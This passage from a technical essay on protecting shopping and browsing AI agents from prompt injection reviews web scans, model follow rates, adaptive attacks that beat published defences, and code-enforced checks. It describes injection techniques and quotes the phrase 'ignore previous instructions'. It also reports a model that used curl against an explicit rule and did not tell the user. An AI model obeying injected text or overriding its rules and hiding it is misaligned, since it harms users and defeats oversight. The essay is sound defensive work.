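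Site owners placed 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl part of the collection, independent contributors such as people posting job advertisements placed 18%, and commenters placed 2%. This is a reason to doubt designs that trust a site's owner and suspect only its reviewers. Most of these owners, however, seem to want to annoy or repel crawlers. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers, and only 13 injections were attempts to steal data.

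The injections were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about eight in every million. They are much more common where the writer has something to gain. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, over a thousand times the rate for web pages. The article also describes white text on a white background as an old trick for fooling search engines.

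Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had the Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away, including a lure to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious category, which covers data theft and destructive commands, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the growth could be from a very small base. It described the malicious cases as mostly unsophisticated. In the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint reported a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can make payments.

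In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a write-up for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217,097,223 responses from the September 2026 Common Crawl. A total of 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, and 7,271 of them used it to point agents to another resource, usually a text file written for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. IlSoftware.it describes one of the more serious headers, which was worded as part of a security check and contained an instruction for agents to run a command that downloads and runs a program. The program was a legitimate scanner, and the site was a research project set up to see which agents would comply.

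Andrews's thirty sites are roughly compatible with the results of Khodayari and colleagues, who found only 285 sites with injections of any kind in half of a Common Crawl release. Andrews looked at a tenth of one. Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on 1,640 sites overall, but most of their sites came from Censys, where they had searched directly for the telltale phrases.

All these figures are lower bounds. A keyword search misses other languages, disguised spellings, text inside images and any wording not on its list. It could easily miss the lamp shop's line, which isn't phrased as a command. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, and a site can show its crawler a clean version.

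### How often models follow hidden text

To test whether such text works, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four representations, making 5,200 runs in total. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Representation | Followed the injection | Run failed |
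|---|---|---|
| Stripped text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

These results do not show that raw responses are the safest format. HTML and raw responses are long, and many pages did not fit in a model's context window, so some attacks may have failed only because the model produced no summary.

But failed runs can't explain the whole gap. If every failed run had instead followed the injection as often as models of the same size did on stripped text (8% for small models and at most 3.4% for the others), the combined rate for HTML and raw responses would still be under 2%. The researchers think markup helps because it shows the model that the text was hidden. It probably does, but only if the model detects the clue and acts on it. In six runs, a model identified the injection as malicious and followed it anyway, in one case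 by switching to German.

The models in this experiment also had no tools, and the test measured whether the injection changed a summary, not whether it would have changed a later action such as a payment. A real agent might resist injections better, because its developer has added instructions and safeguards, or worse, because it reads many pages over a long task. The choice of model matters too, since small models followed 4.2% of injections overall and the two closed-source models followed 0.6%.

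Smaller tests on working assistants had similar results. In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* gave twelve consumer assistants a product page for earbuds that contained a hidden injection, and asked what a buyer should know. One assistant obeyed the injection and three warned the user. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that everyday jobs such as checking whether a site was up could bring the headers into the models' input. The models did not act on them by default. In nine other runs, the user had asked them to do whatever the site directed, and they complied in seven. People may well give that permission innocently, for example by asking an agent to follow the setup steps on a website.

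*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test on a system of agents that Saxton runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections, with a normal price list and six planted instructions, one each in an HTML comment, a `display:none` block, white text, alt text, a one-pixel element and a visible note to AI assistants. Five were instructions to take an action, such as emailing his configuration files to an outside address, and the sixth was to say that the £52 subscription was free. His text extractor dropped the comment and the alt text, but the other four instructions reached the models as ordinary page text.

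Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the model gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and didn't follow them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none. This is encouraging, but the test was only three runs on one page, and the instructions were rather blatant. Saxton doesn't rely on the result, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control." His system also has code that blocks an agent from writing, sending or running anything once it has read a page.

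### Filtering by what a person could see

If most injections are invisible, an obvious defence is to remove invisible text before the model reads the page. Ordinary code can do this without judging what the text means. It loads the page in a browser and looks up each element's computed style, the final values for colour, size and so on after the browser has applied all the style rules. The filter might work like this:

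```
keep a piece of text only if
    neither its element nor any element around it has display "none"
    its own visibility is not "hidden"
    all the opacities around it, multiplied together, are at least 0.1
    its letters and its box are larger than 1 pixel
    its contrast with the background is above a chosen minimum
    a visitor could scroll to it
    no other element covers it
```

Contrast has a standard formula. If *L* is the brightness of a colour on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, then

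```
contrast = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)
```

White text on a white background has a contrast ratio of 1, and black on white has a ratio of 21. Mid-grey letters on white have a ratio of about 4.5, and most people can read them easily. If the developer sets the filter's minimum at 4.5, it may delete a shop's pale grey delivery charges, and the agent will get the total wrong. If the minimum is 1.2, an attacker can get text past the filter by choosing a colour with a ratio of 1.3. A photograph or pattern behind the letters makes the ratio harder to calculate because there is no single background colour.

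*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) uses a filter of this kind as the first of three defences in a browser extension. The filter blocks a page if text has an opacity below 0.1, a font size near zero or a position outside the window, with exceptions for accessibility labels and for content further down the page. In a test with 678 attacks, it stopped 89, or 13.1%. Most of the others didn't use hidden text, so the filter couldn't have caught them. But 240 of the 678 attacks did hide text with styling, so it missed at least 151 of the kind it was meant to catch. Some of these put the text behind other layers, which the filter doesn't check for.

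The published algorithm also checks only the element directly around the text. In CSS, an element inside a transparent box still has its own opacity value of 1, although nobody can see it, so an attacker could get past the check by wrapping the text in one more element. A developer can fix this by checking every surrounding element, as in the rule above.

### What the filter misses

The simplest way past the filter is to put the instruction in visible text. A visitor to the lamp shop is unlikely to read all 400 reviews, but the agent may well read every one. Pages that look useful can also do harm. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes a report by Ars Technica that documentation files on more than 100 websites refer to potentially dangerous code, which many agents then install automatically. Deleting hidden text doesn't prevent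 this, because the ordinary purpose of these files is to give instructions.

Detectors that use a model to judge the text also have trouble with visible attacks. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on realistic web pages. The models were good at finding instructions in comments and hidden form fields, but worse at finding them in a visible footer or table cell that the attacker had rewritten. Their average accuracy fell from 84.9% for blunt commands to 74.6% for instructions in the style of the surrounding text, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

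Text inside an image gets past the filter because the DOM contains only a reference to the image. An agent that reads stripped text won't see the words either, but one that works from screenshots will. A site can also supply its own font that displays the character code for one letter as a different letter. The text passes every style check, but the visitor reads a harmless sentence while the model receives a different one.

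Some sites may send different pages to agents and to people. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had correctly classified the crawler as one. A site that can do this can include hidden text only in the pages it sends to agents, so a developer who opens the page in their own browser may find nothing wrong. The filter can still work if it checks the same copy that the model will read. If the code loads the page once for the check and again for the model, the server can send a clean page the first time. Scripts on the page can also change the text after the check, so the code should save the filtered text and give the model only that.

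Much hidden text is legitimate. Screen-reader labels such as "opens in a new window" often sit in a one-pixel box or far off the left edge of the page, where an attacker would also hide text. Shops keep delivery terms in sections that stay hidden until a visitor clicks, and their JSON-LD may contain the clearest statement of the price. Legitimate text that resembles an attack also makes detectors less accurate. In the BrowseSafe tests, average accuracy was 90.2% on pages without such look-alikes and 81.2% on pages with three.

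Lan and Kaul exempt accessibility labels from deletion. But the shop's owner writes those labels and can put anything in them, so each exemption gives the attacker a place to write. An agent that uses accessibility snapshots has the same problem even without a filter, because the snapshots include the labels.

Filtering is still worth doing because it removes much of the crude hidden text found in scans and leaves the model less to read. On a large site, it also forces attackers to write where other visitors and moderators may notice and report them. Headers are an easy place to start because code can use the few it needs, such as the file type, and pass none of them to the model.

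A developer can't treat the remaining text as safe, because the filter doesn't check who wrote it. Some designs therefore mask text by its author instead of its visibility. The owner of the lamp shop, or the people behind the fraudulent sites that Zscaler found, could move the hidden line into the product description, and the filter would pass it on unchanged. Filtered text should keep its untrusted label, and the code that checks the payment should work exactly as if no filter had run.

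## What makes a check deterministic, and why reliable checks should avoid the model

The payment check doesn't need a filter because it relies on nothing from the page. In the simple version below, `order` is a record the code saved before the agent fetched anything.

```
def pay(payee, amount):
    if order.spent + amount > order.limit:
        return "refused"
    order.spent = order.spent + amount
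    bank.send(payee, amount)
```

A check is deterministic, in the sense that matters here, if it meets three conditions:

- Ordinary code applies a fixed rule.
- The attacker cannot write the information that decides the result.
- No model can overrule the result.

An attacker who controls the model's output can choose `amount`. This doesn't weaken the check, because `amount` is the sum the bank will send, and the code checks it against a limit and a running total that the attacker can't change. Checking the price on the shop's page instead would give no protection, because the page could show £58 while the checkout charged £95.

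To put the limit in the record, the user could type it into a box, or a model could extract it from the user's request before any web page enters its context window. The model might misread "at most £60 including delivery", but an attacker could not use a web page to cause that mistake.

Developers often miss the condition about overruling. Suppose the code looks up the shop in a list of dangerous sites, finds it and adds the result to the context window. The hidden line may state that the list is out of date. The model then weighs the two, so it makes the decision even though the lookup was accurate. For the result to be binding, the code itself has to refuse the payment, and the agent must have no other way to pay.

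### Things that look like deterministic checks

Chrome for Developers defines deterministic guardrails as "precisely reproducible", which matches the everyday meaning of "deterministic". However, a check can give the same result every time and still be easy to fool. The table compares the spending limit with six other candidates.

| Candidate | Fixed rule in code | Attacker can't write the deciding information | No model can overrule it |
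|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit in the payment function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model at temperature zero | No | No | Only if code enforces the answer |
| Rule in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Injection classifier | No | No | Only if code enforces the answer |
| Model forced to answer yes or no | No | No | Only if code enforces the answer |
| Search for suspicious phrases in a page | Yes | No | Only if code enforces the answer |
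| Human approval | Yes, for the button | Only if code fills in the details | Only if code waits for the click |

Temperature sets how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output. But an attacker changes the input, and reproducibility may even help them, because wording that works in their tests on the same model is more likely to work again on the user's agent.

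A rule in the system prompt is more text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case where such a rule failed with no attacker involved. The rule told the model to report a page as inaccessible if the approved tools could not fetch it, and not to try other commands such as `curl`, a common download program. A near-final version of the model cited the rule in its reasoning, argued that it couldn't apply, used `curl` anyway and didn't tell the user. In another case, a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment for running code, did stop an earlier version from reaching the web, because it didn't have the weakness that the model tried to exploit. Anthropic found attempts like these in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

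Chrome's guidance from June 2026 lists four deterministic guardrails. Code can enforce three of them: a limit on the length of tool results, a limit on which sites the agent may contact, and user confirmation. A length limit won't stop a one-line injection, though. The fourth is to acknowledge, in the system instructions, the hint that marks a tool's output as untrusted. This guardrail is probabilistic, because it depends on whether the website sets the hint and how the model responds to the hint and the instruction. The same page also explains it under probabilistic guardrails. Part of it could become deterministic if the agent's code read the hint and applied the untrusted label itself.

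An injection classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or malicious. Developers usually wrap it in a line of code such as `if score > 0.8: block()`. The threshold is fixed, but the score comes from a model that has just read the attacker's text, and attackers can lower it by rephrasing or switching language. In the BrowseSafe tests, attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect, with an average accuracy of 76%.

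Forcing a model to answer yes or no stops an attacker from passing a sentence through the answer, which makes it useful for passing facts from a page. But the answer can still be false. If the question is whether a shop is honest, the attacker only has to get the model to say yes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also change the question. In one example, a model was supposed to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and an added passage redefined the task as spotting spam. The model still gave a one-word label, but for the spam task.

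A regular expression, a pattern that code looks for in text, can be a good check or a bad one. If the code searches a page for "ignore previous instructions", an attacker who controls the page's text can leave the phrase out. If the code accepts a company number only when it consists of exactly eight digits, it rejects any sentence the attacker writes instead. The pattern guarantees only the form of the value, so the eight digits may still belong to the wrong company.

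Human approval depends on what the person sees. Code can refuse to pay until the user clicks a button, and the model can't click it if the button is outside the agent's reach. But if the model writes the text above the button, an attacker may control how the payment is described. The code should fill in the payee and the amount from the call it is about to make. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users to review such requests carefully, but it is hard to predict how many will, and people who approve many payments a day probably won't read each one closely.

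### The argument for keeping the model out

The case for deterministic checks rests on three premises:

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Attackers choose what the model reads, and they can try again.
3. A check that sometimes fails on text an attacker has chosen cannot put a limit on the harm.

It follows that a model which reads untrusted content should not decide anything that must hold every time.

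The separation tests and the role experiments described earlier support the first premise. Narisetty and colleagues argue only that there is no guarantee that a model will refuse an injected instruction, not that such defences always fail. Some of these defences stop most ordinary attacks.

The third premise depends on the difference between random failures and failures that an attacker chooses. A classifier that is right about 99% of ordinary pages could be wrong about every page written by an attacker who has spent an afternoon looking for pages it gets wrong.

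Nasr and colleagues tested the second premise in the study of twelve published defences mentioned earlier. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers out of a model. In the original papers, the defences had usually been tested against a fixed collection of known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In their search method, a model generates variations on a malicious text, a program scores each one by how the target responds, and the best become the starting point for the next round. They also trained models to write attacks, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

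| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell data from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | 96% |
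| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers that screen text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The attacks are often ordinary. One that beat prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as an access check that had to be completed before the user's task. Repeating the user's request, as sandwiching does, doesn't help here, because the model carries out the attacker's task as a step toward fulfilling that request. Another attack, which beat the Protect AI classifier, was a note about a company policy on rescheduling meetings that required deleting a tracking file. A classifier strict enough to block that note would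 also block a lot of real office email.

MELON compares the agent's real run with a second run in which its only task is to summarise what it has read. If the agent makes the same tool call in both, the text probably caused the call. Attackers added a sentence asking any system summarising the text to ignore the instructions above it. The malicious call then appeared only in the real run, so the comparison found no match.

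These attackers had advantages that a dishonest lamp shop might lack. For example, when attacking the classifiers, the search method received the classifier's confidence score after every try. The tests also used models from 2025. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every scenario where both methods were compared, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

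### What repeated attempts add up to

The success rates given earlier for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly label them as coding results. The Decoder attributes them to a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that tests tool-using agents, drawing on the strongest attacks from a public competition. Anthropic's coding tests of the same model, with extended reasoning switched on, found much lower rates of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200.

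If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

```
1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.047, k = 10:     1 − 0.953^10  = 38.2%
p = 0.047, k = 100:    1 − 0.953^100 = 99.2%
```

The measured rates are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts, so the attempts were not independent with equal odds. A simple explanation is that some scenarios are far easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never work in the rest. The chance of at least one success would then be 4.7% with one attempt, about 34% with ten and about 63% with a hundred. These figures are close to the measured rates, but three numbers aren't enough to prove that this is the real pattern.

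If something like this is right, the overall rate is misleading for any particular agent. The developer of the lamp agent doesn't know whether they have built a scenario where attacks never work, however often the attacker retries, or one where each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working. In the second case, an attacker who tries a hundred times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

### Newer models resist far better

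All these figures are about a year old, and models have improved a lot since. Anthropic has retired the Gray Swan benchmark that produced them because its models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. The replacement contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. In July 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

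The models released since then seem to be at least as good. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches the bigger models in coding and computer-use tests but does worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operates a graphical interface.

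This is the best objection to the argument, and for a low-stakes agent it may be good enough. Anthropic also points out that its tests are harsher than real life, because the test attackers can tune their text to the exact scenario. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target agent is set up and risks discovery with every retry.

Yet the results vary a lot with the task. When an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, only 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. In a browser test without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5, 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, which outperforms Opus 5 in several other areas. A developer who switched from Sonnet to Mythos for its abilities would have made attacks about thirty times as likely to succeed in this setting,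 unless other safeguards compensated.

A newer version of a model can also do worse against attacks. In tests where Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, none of 200 attacks succeeded. Anthropic responded that it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that for the next version, Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in this kind of task, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The attacks may have improved or the model may have been weaker, but in either case the earlier result didn't hold for the new version. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also found a decline in resistance to jailbreaks with GPT-6.2.

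A low attack success rate also offers less protection when many agents read the same page. If 10,000 agents running one model read a page whose attack works 0.2% of the time, the attack will succeed 20 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The developer should still choose a robust model, but with a spending limit in code the worst case doesn't depend on that choice.

### Code has bugs, and some judgements have no rule

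Deterministic checks can also fail. The payment function at the start of this section has a bug. If the model calls it with an amount of −500, the sum is below the limit, so the function reduces the running total to −£500. The bank will presumably reject a negative payment, but the total has already changed. The next call, for £500, brings the total back to zero and passes the check, so a user who set a limit of £60 loses £500.

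An attacker who knows the code would find this bug quickly, but so might a reviewer or an automatic test that tries zero, negative and enormous amounts. One extra line that rejects any amount of zero or less fixes it for every page and every model, whereas there is no equivalent one-line fix for a model that follows injected instructions. Small rules are also easier to inspect, which is a reason to keep the payment-checking code short.

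Another complaint is that rules are rigid. The code will refuse a perfect lamp that costs £60.50, even though most people would happily pay the extra 50p. The agent can interrupt the user to ask for a higher limit, which seems tolerable for payments. But users would soon get annoyed and turn off a rule that interrupted them over every web request.

The harder objection is that many judgements can't be written as rules. No short program can decide whether a photograph shows the lamp the user had in mind, or whether a shop's returns policy is fair. Detecting manipulation is no easier. OpenAI compares spotting a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

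Its answer is an analogy with customer service. A company lets its support staff decide which complaints deserve a refund, knowing that some customers will deceive them, and uses software to cap the amount they can give away. Similarly, the lamp agent can let the model pick the lamp while code caps the price at £60, so the user loses at most that much on a poor choice. Some questions that seem to need judgement also contain parts that don't. No rule can settle whether a shop is trustworthy, but code can check an outside register to see whether the company exists.

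Agents that can do almost anything are harder to fit into this scheme. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser, and one attack it found used an email with hidden instructions. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. A rule about recipients wouldn't have helped, since people often write to their bosses, and no simple rule distinguishes a resignation from a holiday notice. Code could still have required the user to click a button before anything was sent, and shown the real recipient and the full text above it. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", which is fair for a general-purpose browser. The developer of a narrower agent, such as one that only buys things, has far fewer actions to write rules for.

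### What model-based defences still add

Most attacks on the open web are crude, and model-based defences stop many of them with little effort. In spotlighting, the simplest of these defences, code marks untrusted text before the model reads it, and the system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as data and not obey it. Delimiting, one of two ways to do this that Chrome for Developers describes, puts the text between tags such as `<untrusted>` and `</untrusted>`. It adds almost no overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the page, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked area.

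The other way is to convert the text into Base64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 plain characters. This encodes the attacker's fake tag along with the rest of the text, so it no longer looks like a tag. The encoded text takes about a third more tokens, and the model has to decode it. Chrome rates this method as appropriate for high-risk uses. It solves the problem of forged tags, but the decoded text still contains the claim that the lamp shop is verified and the spending limit waived, and the model may treat it as true. Nasr and colleagues broke the version that uses delimiters, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for Base64.

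Classifiers can catch attacks that spotlighting misses. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the coding test, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with any success from 13 to 4. Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios, even though Mythos 5 had done badly without it.

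That result is impressive, but a test of this size can't establish that the rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still show no successes about one time in twenty. An earlier version of Anthropic's browser safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, and Anthropic still called even 1% a meaningful risk.

Adding more classifiers helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated, and an attacker can search for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several detectors. Anthropic's two layers are a better combination than two similar filters because one examines incoming text and the other outgoing actions, but both still depend on models.

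Even when a model resists most attacks, a deterministic spending limit reduces the loss from those that succeed. If a malicious page has a 0.2% chance of taking over the agent and the user's account holds £5,000, the average loss per visit without a limit is £10, and the worst case is £5,000. A working limit of £60 reduces the average to 12p and the worst case to £60.

Detection also makes it harder for an attacker to keep retrying. If a classifier flags a page, the code can stop the errand, block the site for other users and alert the developer, so an attacker who needs a hundred attempts may get only three.

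A classifier, like a site's hints about its own tools, should be able to add restrictions but never remove them. If it flags the lamp shop's page, the code cancels the purchase or asks the user. If it finds nothing wrong, the payment function still applies the £60 limit. An attacker who fools the classifier is then no better off than if there were no classifier.

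## Checking facts through an API the model cannot influence

The agent's code already has all the numbers it needs to check the spending limit. Other checks on the lamp shop need outside facts, such as whether anyone has reported the site as fraudulent and whether the company behind it exists. Code can look these up through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, with a fixed form for the replies. Companies House, which keeps the official register of UK companies, gives each record its own web address, and a program can read the record by sending a request to that address.

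Using an API doesn't by itself make a check reliable, because an attacker may still be able to stop the request, change its values or get the agent to disregard the reply.

### Three designs for the same question

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the shop's site is known to be dangerous. The model could judge this from the page, the model could call a lookup tool and report the answer, or ordinary code could call the lookup and act on the answer:

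```
# The model judges from the page
verdict = model("Is this site dangerous?", page)

# The model calls a lookup tool and reports
verdict = model("Check this site with the lookup tool.", page, tools=[lookup])

# Code calls the lookup and acts on the answer
if lookup(page.final_url) != "not listed":
    stop()
```

Zscaler tested the first design on a real fake. DeBank is a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its address is `debank.com`. Someone had set up a copy at `debank.auction`, with a hidden block of text that described the copy as the "verified, authoritative destination" and told models not to mention the word "Auction". Zscaler asked 26 models which addresses they could trust for DeBank, and varied what else the models could see:

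| What the model received | Models that accepted the fake |
|---|---|
| The fake page and the official site | None |
| The fake page and other web sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake page alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

24 of the 26 models were right every time, and newer models may do better. But this was one site, and its hidden block included a familiar instruction to ignore earlier directions, which may have made the fake easier to recognize. A fake without such a block would contain fewer clues. Both mistakes happened when the model had no trusted reference to compare the page with. A developer who has the official address doesn't need a model for this, because ordinary code can detect that `debank.auction` differs from `debank.com`.

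A lookup tool gives the model an answer from a service that the shop can't change. But the model has already read the page, and it can still fail in three ways.

A model that chooses when to call the API may skip the call, for example if it accepts the lamp shop's hidden claim that the shop is verified. Under the system prompt in Zscaler's other test, the agent decided which tools to use, when to use them and how to interpret the results. Four models (two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) paid a fraudulent site in that test. The agent had no lookup tool, so the test doesn't measure how often models skip one, but under that prompt the model would have decided whether to use it.

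The model may also look up the wrong address and get an accurate answer about a different site. The DeBank copy could cause this error because its machine-readable data named the real `debank.com` as the publisher.

Finally, the model may misreport the result. For example, the lookup could return a match for phishing, and the model could write that it found no known threats. The log would then show a correct call and a correct reply, followed by a payment.

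A developer can fix these failures one at a time by forcing the call, filling in the address in code and reading the service's reply directly instead of the model's account of it. With all three fixes, the model has no part in the check, which is the third design. Chrome already works this way for human users. According to Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation*, the browser can check an address's reputation while it is still requesting the page, before it displays anything.

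### Rules for connecting the lookup

The third design works only if the code around the lookup follows a few rules:

1. Code decides when to make the call. The simplest way is to put it inside the function that fetches or pays, so that no other route exists.
2. The identifier comes from the fetcher's own record of the page's final URL, never from the page's text.
3. Code parses the reply against a schema, a description of the fields and types that a valid reply contains, and rejects anything else.
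4. Free text in the reply keeps its untrusted label.
5. A timeout, an error or an unknown answer leads to a refusal.

Google Safe Browsing makes a good worked example. Google's *Overview* describes it as a set of constantly updated lists of unsafe sites, including phishing sites and sites that host malicious software. It is free for non-commercial use, and a company that sells its agent would need the paid equivalent, Web Risk. The pseudocode below checks an address and fetches the page only if the lists don't contain it:

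```
def lookup(url):
    try:
        response = http.get(SAFE_BROWSING, urls=[url], timeout=3)
        reply = parse(response, LookupReply)
    except (Timeout, NetworkError, InvalidReply):
        return "unknown"
    if reply.threats:
        return "listed"
    return "not listed"
```

def fetch(url):
    for hop in range(5):
        if lookup(url) != "not listed":
            raise Refused("site check")
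        response = http.get(url, follow_redirects=False)
        if not response.is_redirect:
            return Page(final_url=url, body=response.body)
        url = absolute(response.location, base=url)
    raise Refused("too many redirects")
```

The schema matters because code could mistake an error message for a reply that reports no threats. Google's *Method*, the reference page for this request, specifies that when Google finds no match, the reply has the normal status code 200 and an empty list of threats. Code that only looks for listed threats could find none in an error message and treat it the same way. The `parse` function should therefore check for status 200 and a valid cache duration, the other field in the reply, before it accepts an empty list.

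The service also checks shorter versions of each address, so a query for `a.b.com/1/2.html` can return a threat for `b.com/`. Code that searched the reply for the exact address would miss this warning about the whole site, so the function above refuses if the list contains any entry.

After a refusal, the model should receive only a fixed message such as "refused: site check". Passing on the service's own error message is risky because it often repeats the address that caused the error, which the attacker may have written.

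Google's instructions for browsers handle errors differently. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode* returns "SAFE" when the network or the server fails. Its *Real Time Mode*, for programs that keep a copy of the lists, returns "UNSURE" and falls back on the copy. Returning "SAFE" is sensible for a browser, since otherwise an outage at Google would stop people from using the web. It is the wrong default for an agent that pays, partly because the shop chooses its own address. If the shop found an address that made the lookup fail, an agent with the browser's default would approve it. Refusing when the lookup fails also stops honest purchases during an outage, so the code can try again a few times and then ask the user. An agent that only reads the news could reasonably keep Google's default.

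The result is called "not listed" instead of "safe" because the service may miss some risky sites. Google's *Permitted Use* requires developers to tell users this, and also that the service may flag some safe sites.

The lookup can also leak private data, because the simple request used here sends Google the full URL, including any order number or email address at the end of it. Google offers another method that takes more work to set up but never sends it the URL. The agent's code sends only the first four bytes of a hash of the URL, Google returns the full hashes of known threats that start with those bytes, and the code checks for a match.

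### Redirects, look-alike domains and late changes

Many software libraries follow redirects automatically. If the code checks an address and then lets the library fetch it, the library may end up at an unchecked site. The `fetch` function above turns this feature off and repeats the lookup at each redirect, which Google's rules allow. If an agent controls a full browser, the code also has to check each navigation, as Chrome does, because scripts on a page can send the browser elsewhere.

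Scripts can change the path in the address bar without loading a new page, but they can't change the domain this way. A check on who runs the site should therefore use only the domain.

Two different addresses may look the same to a person, and one address can be written in several ways. Code should therefore convert addresses to a standard form before it compares them. Google's *URLs and Hashing* lists the steps, which include changing capitals to lower case, decoding escaped characters and removing dots at either end of the host name. Removing the dots would have made the two Perplexity addresses in the Comet attack identical. The code converts letters from outside the basic Latin alphabet with Punycode, an encoding that uses only plain letters, digits and hyphens. If a familiar name has a Cyrillic "а" in the middle, it looks right on the screen, but its Punycode version is obviously different.

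The comparison must be exact. Code that checks whether an address contains `debank.com` will accept `debank.com.example.net`, and code that checks whether the host name ends in `debank.com` will accept `notdebank.com`. A safer method is to extract the registered domain and check that it equals `debank.com`. Software can find the registered domain with the Public Suffix List, which records endings such as `.co.uk` under which people register names.

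A site can still change after it passes the check, or Google can list it a minute later. Google's *Migration From V4* reports that, as of 2021, 60% of sites that delivered attacks lived for less than ten minutes, while programs using the older version of the service typically took 20 to 50 minutes to update their lists. The newer version's data is more current, but a clean result from the start of the errand may still be out of date when the agent pays. The code should therefore repeat the lookup just before the payment. Each reply includes a limit on how long a program may reuse it. Google lets programs extend that limit to as much as 24 hours for a clean result, but an agent that makes payments shouldn't do this.

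Repeating the lookup won't help if Google hasn't found the site yet. A shop that exists for only ten minutes may well be gone before it appears on any list, so the agent needs other checks.

### Looking up the company

The lamp shop prints a company number at the bottom of its page. Code can extract the number, confirm that it has the right form and request the matching record from Companies House, which describes its data as live and real-time:

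```
def company_active(number):
    if not fullmatch("[0-9]{8}", number):
        return False
    try:
        response = companies_house.get(number, timeout=3)
        record = parse(response, CompanyRecord)
    except (Timeout, NetworkError, InvalidReply):
        return False
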